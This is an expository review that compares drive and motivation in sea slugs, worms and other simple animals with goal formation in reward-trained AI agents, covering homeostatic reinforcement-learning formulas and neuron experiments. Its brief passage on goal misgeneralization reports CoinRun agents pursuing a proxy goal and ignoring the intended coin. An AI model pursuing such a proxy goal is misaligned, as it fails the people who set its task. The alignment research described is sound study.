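# Motivation in simple animals and the formation of goals in trained AI agents

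## Drives, goals and trained agents: what is being compared

*Pleurobranchaea californica* is a blind, predatory sea slug from the coast of California. It eats other sea slugs, including members of its own species, and finds them by smell and touch. A hungry slug turns towards the odour of food and attacks, while a full one turns away from the same odour. *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision* (Hirayama, Catanho and colleagues, 2012) describes gradations in between. Very hungry slugs attack even mildly noxious things such as acidic seawater, while half-fed ones may avoid a weak food stimulus and attack a strong one. Turning away makes sense in a cannibal species because the odour may come from another slug that is looking for food.

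The odour is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the animal. Hunger is a drive, an internal influence that changes how strongly an animal pursues one kind of outcome, and experimenters can sometimes find where it acts. *Attack or retreat?*, a plain-language account from the University of Illinois, describes how researchers removed the slug's nervous system and stimulated a sensory nerve in a dish. The motor nerves fired as they would for a turn towards the stimulus if the slug had been hungry, and as they would for a turn away if it had been full. The isolated nervous system had therefore kept a good part of whatever makes up the slug's hunger.

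The comparison is between the slugs, worms, flies and young fish studied in work of this kind and artificial neural networks that engineers train with rewards to act over many steps, from programs that run mazes to language models that operate a computer. These agents also face outcomes that they cannot have together. Does anything like the slug's change of course happen in them, and can biologists' knowledge of animals help predict it?

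### Small nervous systems

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when those signals add up to enough, sends an electrical pulse to the cells it connects with. An excitatory connection makes the receiving cell more likely to fire. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a sensory neuron called ASH that responds to noxious chemicals and to touch on the nose. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) presents a simulation in which ASH excites the cells that make the worm move backwards.

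An inhibitory connection lets activity in one neuron reduce activity in another. This gives a nervous system a simple way for one behaviour to block another. The sea slug needs a pair of neurons called A1 to swim away from danger, and their firing also suppresses feeding, according to *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance*. This suppression is a small part of arbitration, the process that determines which of several incompatible behaviours an animal carries out.

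A neuromodulator, such as serotonin, is a chemical that alters how readily many neurons respond, often for minutes or longer. In *Neuromodulatory Control of a Goal-Directed Decision*, Hirayama, Moroz and colleagues (2014) applied taurine, which slugs normally avoid, to one side of the mouth region in 20 slugs that were not especially hungry. Eighteen turned away. Twelve minutes after a serotonin injection, only three turned away, eleven did not turn, and six turned towards the taurine. The injection reduced avoidance more than it produced approach, but both changes were different responses to the same stimulus. An internal state is a lasting condition that alters the response to the same input, and the term applies to networks as well as to animals.

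Experimenters like these animals because they have so few neurons. *C. elegans* has 302, and biologists have mapped the connections among them. The sea hare *Aplysia* has about 10,000 and the great pond snail about 25,000, according to *Aging and disease-relevant gene products in the neuronal transcriptome*. Many of these cells are large and sit on the surface, where an electrode can reach them. Researchers can also recognise many of them individually in different animals, so they can measure the same cell repeatedly in many individuals. According to *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*, experimenters need such measurements to tell differences between animals from changes over time within one animal.

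### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by reward become more likely. Many of the field's core ideas came from research on animal learning, a history that Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, trace in detail. The usual objective is to make the expected value of

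r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In most current agents, the policy is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units that each add up their inputs and pass on a number. The network's weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training changes the weights, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the units produce for a particular input, and they change from step to step. So if a trained agent with fixed weights has anything like hunger, it must show up in the agent's activations or observations. Some networks feed their activations back into themselves at the next step, which allows an internal state to last.

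Such an agent differs from a simulated animal whose drives were programmed in. *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* describes Cyberslug, a computer version of *Pleurobranchaea* that changes its response to prey as it fills up because the programmers put satiety into its equations. Cyberslug shows that a few simple equations are enough to produce this behaviour, but it isn't evidence that training by reward would produce it.

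Language-model agents are a more complicated case. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. An agent built on one receives its task and history as text, sometimes with screenshots, and produces text that includes commands such as keystrokes and mouse clicks. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual training stages as prediction of raw data, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Reward enters only in the last two. Developers intend some of these stages specifically to shape the values the model acts on, and slugs have no comparable history. But the running text serves as the agent's memory, so people can read part of whatever internal state it has.

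### Reward is not the same as a goal

A goal, in the sense that covers both slugs and networks, is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. Many cognitive scientists use a stricter definition. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to guide rational behaviour, and they cite reward devaluation experiments as a test for them. In one, the experimenter moves the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence of a goal; if it keeps going, it may have only a habit. A sated slug turning away from food is not enough to show a goal in this stricter sense, because a fixed link from a full stomach to an avoidance turn would produce the same behaviour.

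Reward is a number that the training process uses. It may be absent once training ends, and what the agent then pursues depends on which tendencies the reward happened to strengthen. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. *Institutional AI* (2026) retells an example from the video game CoinRun. Agents that had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level kept running to the end and ignored the coin when experimenters placed it elsewhere.

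The order of training matters too. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained most of them on a second. They tested the resulting 108 agents by offering each one pairs of objects in a maze, a choice it had not faced in training. After the second stage, agents still somewhat favoured features of the first target, even when the second target did not share them, so their goals could not be inferred from the current reward alone.

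Nobody has a settled account of what goals language-model agents form. The essay *What goals will AIs have?* sets out rival hypotheses about a future agent, which might pursue its written specification, its developers' intentions, a distorted version of either, reward, or proxies that tracked reward during training. The essay also allows for mixtures, in which an agent might weigh two goals against each other all the time, or pursue one under some condition and the other otherwise. Shard theory similarly proposes that training leaves a network with many influences, each triggered by particular situations. The sea slug resembles both kinds of mixture, since hunger shifts the balance by degrees but the slug turns either one way or the other.

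### Who has made the comparison

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, use the worm *C. elegans* to address a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with the goals and values of the people who run them. Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values, so an observer cannot infer values from behaviour alone. They therefore want an animal whose behaviour depends very little on beliefs about the future. The worm suits them because its wiring is known and because, on their account, it can link cues across the senses but not across time, so its movements reflect the current stimulus. Their affective-taxis hypothesis treats motivation as steering along gradients of bodily need. They aim to build AI that represents human feelings, which is quite different from predicting what goals a reward will produce in a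 network, and they concede that people would require a far richer model than worms do.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme for neuroscientists and people who fund safety work. It evaluates eight ways the study of brains might make AI safer, including copying the robustness of sensory systems, training AI on brain data and working out the brain's own reward functions. The team assesses which risks each approach would reduce and whether it is feasible. Some proposals aim at robustness, meaning safe behaviour when inputs are unfamiliar. Others would help designers specify what they want, or give people better ways to check that a system works as intended.

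The roadmap addresses motivation in its discussion of competing objectives. Engineers commonly add objectives together, L = β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₃, with a weight β for each, but Mineault and colleagues observe that one term often dominates the rest. Animals balance objectives better, as when a thirsty zebra weighs its thirst against the crocodiles in the water hole. The researchers propose testing agents on such conflicts and comparing their choices with those of animals and humans. They also note that many biological rewards are homeostatic, meaning that they help keep a bodily variable near a target, so water stops being rewarding once thirst has gone. In conventional reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed function of the environment. The researchers suggest that an agent with homeostatic drives would gain less and less from turning the world into paperclips. This is advice on building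 agents and does not establish whether existing ones behave this way. They also acknowledge that present data do not uniquely determine the brain's objectives.

Other researchers have used biologists' methods to study trained agents without adopting a theory of motivation. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) analysed the behaviour and internal activity of a trained, simulated rodent, and *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021) did much the same for agents that follow odours through turbulent air. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) argue that such analysis should be routine. They say that reward curves give little insight into how an agent solves its task, so they studied foraging agents in a simulated world, ForageWorld, much as biologists study animals.

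### Behaviour, mechanism and method

These projects make different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The claim that animals and agents behave alike is about their choices. It can be tested by varying the need while holding the stimulus constant and seeing whether the choice changes. A positive result would be useful for prediction even if nobody knew the cause, but it would not show that animals and agents share a mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce the same turn, as Cyberslug shows.

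A claim of shared mechanism is harder to establish. The sensible version of the claim concerns procedure, for example that some internal quantity tracks a need and redirects the response to a stimulus. It cannot concern chemistry, because networks contain no serotonin and the chemistry varies even among animals. Hirayama and colleagues note in their 2012 paper that the roles of dopamine, octopamine and serotonin in reward differ markedly among mammals, insects and molluscs, although reward mechanisms do similar jobs in all three. To test the claim about procedure, a researcher has to find the quantity, change it and watch whether behaviour follows. The serotonin injections in slugs were a test of this kind. The counterpart in networks is steering, which means changing a network's internal activity while it runs.

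The claim about methods requires the least similarity between animals and agents. Recording, intervention and observation of behaviour could all work on trained agents that resemble animals in no interesting way. They might even work better, since, as Mineault and colleagues explain, AI researchers can read every weight and activation, present any input they like and make edits that are impossible in a living brain. Success with these methods would therefore not show that an agent's goals are like an animal's.

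### Five predictions

The following predictions for trained agents are inferred from the animal findings, and an agent could fail any of them. None of these works lists them. The satiation prediction is that a goal influences the agent less as the need behind it is met, and that the agent acts on the larger unmet need. The persistence prediction is that an agent with several needs stays with one for a while and does not switch at every small change in their balance. The shared-state prediction is that the level of a common internal state determines which goal the agent pursues, without a separate channel for each goal. The no-fixed-ranking prediction is that the agent's choice of goal depends on circumstances, so no single order of priority describes it. The habituation prediction is that responses to repeated harmless inputs decline, recover with time and return after a strong new stimulus.

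Existing evidence complicates at least one of these. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each maze agent, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, so each agent's preferences were close to a fixed ranking. But the mazes gave the agents no need that could rise and fall, so they never went through a change like the slug's before and after a meal.

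## Formal models of drives

To predict how an agent will behave as its needs rise and fall, a model must specify what a drive is and how it leads to a choice. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the zoological study of behaviour, gave an early and influential account. He started from the observation that an animal's reaction to the same stimulus usually varies. *Ethology*, a review for students (Beer, 1963), describes how, after an animal performs an act such as swallowing prey, the stimulus that triggered it may have no effect for a while. Later a weaker stimulus is enough, and eventually the animal may perform the act with no stimulus at all. Lorenz had a hand-fed starling that performed the complete sequence of catching and eating prey when no prey was there.

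Lorenz proposed that each behaviour has its own internal supply of energy. The energy builds up until the animal starts searching, and the final act uses it up. If the right stimulus never comes, the energy may trigger the act anyway, as in the starling. It may also trigger an irrelevant behaviour, which is how ethologists explained birds that preen in the middle of a fight. A textbook passage on *the hydraulic model of instinctive behaviour* dates Lorenz's comparison with a hydraulic system to 1950. One can picture a tank that fills steadily, with a valve that opens under either a push from outside or the pressure inside. The model needs only one number for each behaviour, which rises with the time since the animal last performed it and drops when the animal performs it again.

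Robert Hinde, a British zoologist, argued in papers published between 1956 and 1960 that a single number cannot represent a drive. Beer sets out the objection in the second part of *Ethology* (1964). If a single drive lay behind a behaviour, different measures of that behaviour, such as how often the animal does it, how quickly it starts and how weak a stimulus can set it off, should largely agree. Hinde found that such measures often agreed poorly. Beer likewise found in nesting gulls that one measure of the tendency to incubate could contradict another. Hinde also showed chaffinches the same alarming stimulus repeatedly and analysed how their mobbing waned. His analysis required effects lasting seconds, minutes and weeks, some strengthening the response and others weakening it, which the level of a single tank cannot represent.

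The objection also applies to trained agents. Suppose an agent collects fewer coins after gathering several. Before concluding that a drive has weakened, researchers should check whether the agent also sets out more slowly, gives up sooner and accepts only shorter detours. If only one of these behaviors changes, the cause may be much narrower than a drive.

Ethologists tried to avoid claims about hidden energy by speaking of a "tendency", meaning only the probability that an animal would do something in a given situation. This is a reasonable way to summarise observations, but it cannot explain them. Beer pointed out that two colleagues studying terns had derived a tendency to approach the nest from how often the birds approached, and then used that tendency to explain why they did. A drive explains behaviour only if it can be measured apart from that behaviour, for example by hours without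 food or the amount of water in the body.

### Competition for the muscles

In their 1975 paper on the "behavioural final common path", David McFarland and Richard Sibly asked how several tendencies produce one action. They started from the fact that an animal cannot use the same muscles for two incompatible activities at once. Whatever happens earlier in the nervous system, at some point one activity must take control of the muscles and exclude the other.

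In one model, an animal's condition is a point in a space whose axes are the factors that influence its behaviour. Some factors are internal, such as hunger, and others are external, such as the strength of a food smell. For each activity, lines join the combinations of factors that make it an equally strong candidate, as contour lines on a map join places of equal height. A very hungry animal that faces a faint smell may lie on the same line as a slightly hungry animal that faces a strong one. The strongest candidate controls behaviour, so the animal changes activity when its condition crosses a boundary where the two strongest candidates are equal.

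This account assumes less than Lorenz's. It requires the candidates to be comparable at the point of decision, but leaves open whether hunger and thirst act through a common internal state or through separate channels that meet only at the end. Competition alone is therefore not evidence for the shared-state prediction. Engineers have built on the same general idea. *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* describes a program with "motivation units", which were indirectly inspired by Lorenz. Their activity represents how strongly the machine is disposed to stand or walk, or to go forwards or backwards.

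### Drive as a distance

What neither account supplies is a way for an animal to learn what to do about its needs. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals learn whatever reduces their drives. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward that a learning algorithm can use. They list the variables that a body regulates, such as glucose and water, and give each a target. The drive D is a kind of distance between the present levels and the targets:

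D = (|target₁ − level₁|ⁿ + |target₂ − level₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers D:

r = D before − D after

The modeller chooses the exponents n and m. If both are 2, D is the straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin mostly assume that n > m > 1, which gives large deficits a disproportionately large effect on D.

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water has a drive of √(6⁴ + 2⁴) = √1312, or about 36.2. One unit of food lowers the drive to √(5⁴ + 2⁴), about 25.3, while one unit of water lowers it only to √(6⁴ + 1⁴), about 36.0. The reward is therefore 10.9 for the food and 0.2 for the water. The table is for an animal that always takes the larger reward and chooses food when the two are equal.

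| Hunger deficit | Thirst deficit | Drive D | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 36.2 | 10.9 | 0.2 | food |
| 5 | 2 | 25.3 | 8.8 | 0.3 | food |
| 4 | 2 | 16.5 | 6.6 | 0.5 | food |
| 3 | 2 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0.8 | food |
| 2 | 2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | food |
| 1 | 2 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | water |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | food |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | water |
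| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | neither |

Food loses value as the animal eats, and beyond the target it becomes a punishment. In the water column, the reward rises from 0.2 to 2.7 while thirst stays at 2, because hunger, which had been reducing the value of water, is declining. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with experiments in which one need suppresses the motivation to satisfy another. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for instance, and calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

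These effects depend on the exponents. With only one need, D is the deficit raised to the power n/m. If n equals m, every unit of food is worth the same until the animal reaches its target, where the value turns negative. If m is 1, thirst has no effect on the value of food. So a target does not by itself produce a gradual loss of appetite or competition between values. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) requires only that the drive function be lowest at the target and rise with distance from it.

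A 1969 experiment by McFarland, which Keramati and Gutkin simulate, distinguishes this account from Lorenz's tank. McFarland first trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. That key then stopped working, and pecking a yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly into the stomach in the other. The animals that received water by mouth began pecking the yellow key regularly and later slowed down, while those that received it in the stomach never took up the key. When water came by both routes, when the animals stopped depended only on the total amount, regardless of how much had bypassed the mouth. If drinking used up a store of drinking energy, water that the animals never swallowed should not have affected when they stopped.

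The same experiment is hard for Hull's theory to explain, because water in the stomach reduces thirst but did not teach the animals to peck. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of what the food or drink will do for the body. The estimate is usually good, but it is wrong for saccharine, which tastes like sugar and contains no energy. This resembles goal misgeneralization, because the animal is rewarded by sweetness, a feature that used to coincide with what it needed.

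### Why reward and stability coincide

Keramati and Gutkin's main result concerns an agent that discounts later rewards, so that γ is below 1. The best policy for collecting their reward is also the best policy for keeping drive low. The proof is short. Write D₀ for the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

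Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, so the left side increases only if the discounted sum of drives, in the bracket on the right, decreases.

Discounting gives the agent a reason to avoid large rises in drive. Suppose the drive starts at 4 and γ is 0.9. A path from 4 to 1 to 0 earns 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, while a path from 4 to 9 to 0 earns −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1, so the agent prefers the first. Without discounting, both paths earn 4, because the reward lost when the drive rises is regained when it falls. The agent would then have no reason to avoid nearly starving, as long as it eventually ate.

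The proof compares paths that start from the same internal state and end at the target. If a path of w steps ends elsewhere, a leftover term −γʷD_w remains, which shrinks toward zero as the path gets longer if the drive is bounded. The proof also assumes that the agent's estimate of an outcome's effect on the body is correct on average. It applies only to an optimal policy and does not guarantee that training will find one.

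In the original model, the agent's internal state changes only when it acts, so an agent that reached its targets could stop forever. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the internal state drift continuously, as it does in a body that uses up its food, and shows that the equivalence still holds. Others have since trained neural networks on such rewards, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

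Because the agent adds up future drive, it may act before it needs anything. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which rats received a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats received the signal without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agent learned a similar response because that response reduced the total deviation. This complicates tests for satiation in trained agents, since a full agent that keeps eating may have no sense of being full, or may have learned that food will soon be scarce.

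### From the formula to the predictions

The satiation prediction follows from the table. As the agent meets a need, each further unit is worth less, and meeting a larger unmet need brings a larger reward. Keramati and Gutkin derive these effects for animals. Extending them to trained networks is an inference that holds only under conditions a tester would have to arrange.

The portions must be comparable. If hunger is 6 and thirst is 5.5, one unit of food is worth 7.8, but a drink that restores three units of water is worth 10.5, so the agent should drink even though hunger is the larger need. Distance also matters, because discounting reduces the value of food that takes a long time to reach.

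The reward must also depend on the need. Keramati and Gutkin explain overeating by adding a bonus T, which the animal gets from very tasty food however full it is. With a single need and n/m = 2, the bonus has the same effect as raising the target by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrient in a portion. If T is 4 and K is 1, the animal settles two units above its proper level. A conventional reward of one point per coin consists entirely of such a bonus. Agents trained on it have no need to satisfy, so the satiation prediction would not be contradicted if they never lost interest in coins. It would be contradicted if an agent trained in a world where it could have too much of something kept collecting it after it had enough.

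Persistence is harder to get, and the homeostatic reward does not produce it. From the row where both deficits are 2, the agent in the table switches between food and water at every step. The same happens with larger deficits. Suppose that both start at 6 and that each also grows by half a unit per step. The agent eats, which leaves hunger at 5.5 and thirst at 6.5, then drinks, which returns both to 6. It will keep alternating forever, one mouthful at a time. This works well if switching takes no time or effort, because keeping the deficits level also keeps D low, but if the food and water are at opposite ends of a field, the agent will spend most of its time walking between them.

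Now suppose the agent loses 5 units of reward each time it changes activity. When hunger is 5.5 and thirst is 6.5, water is worth 9.2 and food 5.1. The difference of 4.1 is less than the penalty, so the agent eats again. When hunger is 5 and thirst is 7, the difference is 7.7, and the agent switches to drinking. Because switching back would also incur the penalty, it drinks four units of water before it returns to the food. A penalty of 10 lengthens these bouts to six units.

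Mutual inhibition has a similar effect without any charge. Suppose the strength of each tendency equals its deficit, and the current activity subtracts 2.5 from the strength of the other tendency. While the agent eats, thirst rises by one unit relative to hunger at every step, and the agent switches only when thirst is 3 units ahead. It then drinks until hunger is 3 units ahead, which takes six steps. A thermostat similarly switches a boiler on at one temperature and off at another, so that the boiler does not start and stop every few seconds. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, by contrast, the larger need suppresses the smaller one whatever the agent is doing, so the agent switches to the other resource sooner.

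A trained agent should therefore persist with one need only if switching put it at a disadvantage during training, or if its network has acquired some form of inhibition between activities. An experimenter could tell these apart by putting food and water side by side. An agent that persists only to avoid walking should begin to alternate between them, while an agent with inhibition between its activities should still eat and drink in separate bouts. It is also possible that the agent learned to persist because walking was a disadvantage in training, and continues out of habit when it no longer has to walk.

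### The affective-taxis hypothesis

Keramati and Gutkin place the agent in a space of bodily variables. Sennesh and Ramstead begin with movement through physical space. Taxis is movement guided by a stimulus, as when a worm crawls towards a smell, and their hypothesis is that evolution later turned the same machinery inwards, to steer the animal through its own bodily states. The reward at time t is

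r(t) ≈ d/dt log γ(z(t); β(t))

Here z is the animal's position, γ is the density of attractants there (not a discount factor), and β is how much each attractant currently matters to the body. Reward is the rate at which the logarithm of attractant density changes as the animal moves. It is positive when conditions improve along the animal's path and negative when they worsen. An animal that stays still on the richest spot receives no reward.

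Because of the logarithm, the reward depends only on relative change. A smell that doubles from 10 to 20 gives the same reward as one that doubles from 100 to 200 in the same time. Some sensory neurons appear to work this way, which biologists call fold-change detection. If the surroundings and the animal's needs change slowly compared with its movement, the reward also equals the steepness of the log density times the animal's speed times the cosine of the angle between its heading and the steepest uphill direction. At a given speed, a worm therefore gets the most reward by heading straight up the slope and none by crawling along a contour.

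Sennesh and Ramstead do not specify how β enters the density, and the choice affects what their model predicts. If hunger multiplied the whole density by a constant, the logarithm would turn that constant into an added term, leaving the slope unchanged, and a hungry worm would steer exactly like a full one. Need must therefore change the balance between attractants or stretch the differences in log density. In either case, feeding reduces the weight on food and another attractant takes over, a succession of needs that Sennesh and Ramstead expect. The satiation prediction therefore follows from their model too. A limited form of persistence may also follow, since an animal close to food mostly senses the slope towards that food and would leave only after the balance of needs had shifted considerably.

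The two formulas define reward in similar ways. Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive can be read as −log p, where p is the probability of finding an animal of a given species in a particular bodily state. Reward is then an increase in log p. For Sennesh and Ramstead, it is an increase in log γ. In both theories, an animal is rewarded when the quantity increases, but not for keeping it at its maximum.

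Sennesh and Ramstead hope to help alignment research by narrowing the search for the values behind people's behaviour. If reward in the brain is always the slope of a surface along the animal's path, many candidate reward functions could be ruled out, and researchers might reconstruct the surface from movements instead of relying on people's ratings, as present methods mostly do. Knowing the form of the reward does not fully separate values from beliefs, though, because the movement of animals that learn to anticipate reflects the slope they expect as well as the one they are on. Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that methods for inferring rewards still cannot always single out one answer.

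Their 2025 paper proposes a model and reports no new experiment. It cites earlier studies of *C. elegans* as support, including work on sensory neurons that respond to relative change and on internal sensors that adjust how much outside cues matter. They also outline a simulated world with attractants, bodily needs and noisy gradients, in which researchers could compare a controller trained on homeostatic reward with controllers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or by copying an animal's movements.

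## Experiments on identified neurons

A formula for drive does not specify which part of an animal holds the level of its drive or how a change in that level redirects behaviour. Physiologists study this by recording from a neuron, making it fire or stopping it from firing. A recording may show that a neuron is more active in hungry animals, but that activity could be a side effect of hunger. Making the neuron fire shows whether it can change the animal's choice, and stopping it shows whether the choice depends on it, at least under the conditions of the experiment.

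### Appetite in the sea slug

In 2014 Hirayama and colleagues measured the slug's hunger by squirting food solutions over the area around its mouth, starting with a very weak one and increasing the concentration tenfold each time. They noted the weakest solution that made the slug extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, and the weakest that made it bite. These feeding thresholds are low in hungry slugs and high in full ones.

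*A common modular design of nervous systems originating in soft-bodied invertebrates* (Gribkova, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that thresholds can vary a million-fold between ravenous hunger and satiety. That is about as wide a range as the test can register. The squid extracts in the 2014 experiments ran from full strength down to a millionth of it, and a slug that ignored the strongest extract received a value one step higher. The million-fold figure is therefore best read as a rough indication that the range is very large.

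Keiko Hirayama and Rhanor Gillette made the central recordings, which Hirayama and colleagues summarise in their 2012 paper. The two researchers removed the nervous systems of slugs whose thresholds they knew and recorded from a nerve that drives the feeding muscles. Even with no food and no body attached, the nerve produced bursts of activity, more often if the slug had been hungry. Across 25 nervous systems, a straight line on logarithmic scales accounted for a little over half of the variation. The researchers left out three more nervous systems that produced no bursts. All three came from slugs with high thresholds, so including them would hardly have weakened the trend.

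The researchers investigated what sets the direction of the turn that an isolated nervous system signals. They took a preparation that signalled a turn away from the stimulated side and put an electrode into a feeding command neuron, a cell whose firing can start the feeding rhythm. When the cell fired, the feeding nerve began to burst rhythmically, and stimulating the same side now produced a signal to turn towards it. When the researchers silenced the cell with an electric current, the feeding rhythm stopped and the preparation again signalled a turn away. Stimulating a nerve from inside the mouth could also reverse the turn.

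This is the best evidence that the feeding network controls the switch, because the stimulus stayed the same and no feeding took place in between. It also suggests that the slug avoids by default and approaches only when its feeding network is active enough. How the network reverses the turn is still unknown. Hirayama and colleagues proposed that a pair of switch neurons would redirect the sensory signal to the other side of the turning network, but they called this an untested hypothesis. Eleven years later, Gribkova and colleagues still described the switch as postulated.

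Besides hunger, the taste and smell of food raise the network's excitation, and memory can raise or lower it. In *Selective prey avoidance learning in the predatory sea slug Pleurobranchaea californica*, Noboa and Gillette (2013) offered the predators a stinging sea slug, *Flabellina iodinea*. Most of the predators bit it, quickly let go, turned away and learned to avoid it. Those with extremely high thresholds ignored it, while those with extremely low thresholds ate the whole animal. Because hunger, taste and memory add up in one network, a strong smell can make up for weak hunger, much as it does along McFarland and Sibly's contour lines.

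Serotonin seems to help set the slug's level of hunger. Its concentration in some neurons of the feeding network varies more than fourfold with satiation, which may be why an isolated nervous system still reflects how hungry the animal was. In 2014 Hirayama and colleagues added serotonin to four isolated nervous systems that had signalled turns away from a stimulus, and within five minutes all four signalled turns towards it. They also fed eight live slugs until they stopped eating, which raised the average biting threshold a hundredfold. They then injected four of these slugs with the substance from which the body makes serotonin. The thresholds of those four returned to their pre-meal levels, although their stomachs were still visibly full.

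The slugs injected with serotonin did not need food but had the appetite of hungry ones, so the drive to eat can occur without the need that normally accompanies it. The experiment is weaker evidence about where serotonin acts, because the injections made the slugs restless in general and increased activity in the turning nerves as well as the feeding nerves. Stimulating a single command neuron is much more specific.

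### From a ranking to costs and benefits

*Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* describes the early view that such choices follow a fixed hierarchy, in which command-like neurons each produce one behaviour and inhibit others. A feeding slug does not withdraw when touched, because neurons in its feeding circuit suppress withdrawal. Escape swimming suppresses feeding, partly through the A1 neurons. Swimming therefore ranks above feeding, and feeding above withdrawal.

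The hierarchy fails when experimenters vary hunger, because the priority of feeding relative to avoidance changes. In the account that replaced it, the benefit of a meal rises with hunger and is weighed against the effort and danger of the attack. The slug can make this trade-off without calculating it if hunger excites the feeding network and feeding and avoidance inhibit each other.

Escape swimming still overrides feeding, which makes sense because missing a meal is less harmful than being eaten. The prediction that behaviors have no fixed ranking is therefore plausible for choices whose benefits and drawbacks change with the animal's state, but less plausible for emergencies.

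Crayfish provide a similar case. When a young crayfish looking for food sees a shadow rushing towards it, it either freezes or flips its tail, which throws it backwards, away from the food. The flip depends on a pair of giant neurons, and researchers recorded their activity with electrodes in the water. When the researchers made the smell of food ten times stronger, a shadow of medium speed that had mostly caused tail-flips now mostly caused freezing. The shift was smaller with a slow shadow, which is easier to escape and normally triggers the flip reliably.

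An experiment on the great pond snail, *Lymnaea stagnalis*, seems to favour a hierarchy. It tested a proposal by Niko Tinbergen, another founder of ethology, that behaviours depend on ranked centres in the nervous system. *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice* reports that touch made snails withdraw and stop feeding even while sugar solution kept flowing over them. The experimenters had starved all 16 snails for two days to make them as responsive to food as possible, which made this a demanding test of whether touch can override feeding. But they tested only one level of hunger, and the slug would also appear to have a fixed ranking if researchers tested it only when full. Similarly, a trained agent's ranking of goals may hold only at the level of need at which researchers measured it.

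### Cyberslug

*Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* turns the slug's circuit into equations. The simulated slug has a level of nutrition that starts at 0.8, rises by 0.3 with each prey it eats and otherwise loses 0.05 per cent of its value at each time step, so that it halves in about 1,400 steps. Satiation rises with nutrition along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to 1. Incentive is the attraction of the current smells minus whatever aversion the slug has learned to them. Apart from a term for the loss of appetite during an avoidance turn, the two combine as

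appetitive state = 0.01 + 1 / (1 + e^(−a × incentive + b × satiation))

where a and b are constants. Above 0.245 the slug turns towards a smell, and below 0.245 it turns away. Rearranging the equation gives the condition for approach:

a × incentive > b × satiation − 1.18

A fuller slug therefore needs a proportionally stronger incentive. If satiation is low enough, the right-hand side is negative and the slug approaches even a smell with a mildly negative value. This matches the real slug's choices when it is partly full and when it is starving.

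The program has two kinds of prey, a harmless one called Hermi and a noxious one called Flab, and Cyberslug learns the value of each smell. After every encounter, the learned value moves halfway to its maximum, from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The researchers placed Cyberslug among three Hermis and ten Flabs, replaced each animal it ate, and ran the simulation for 150,000 steps with satiation and learning on or off. Each figure in the table is an average of six runs.

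| Mechanisms switched on | Prey eaten | Hermis among them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 701 | 21.2% |
| Learning only | 708 | 21.2% |
| Satiation only | 119 | 24.1% |
| Both | 92 | 82.5% |

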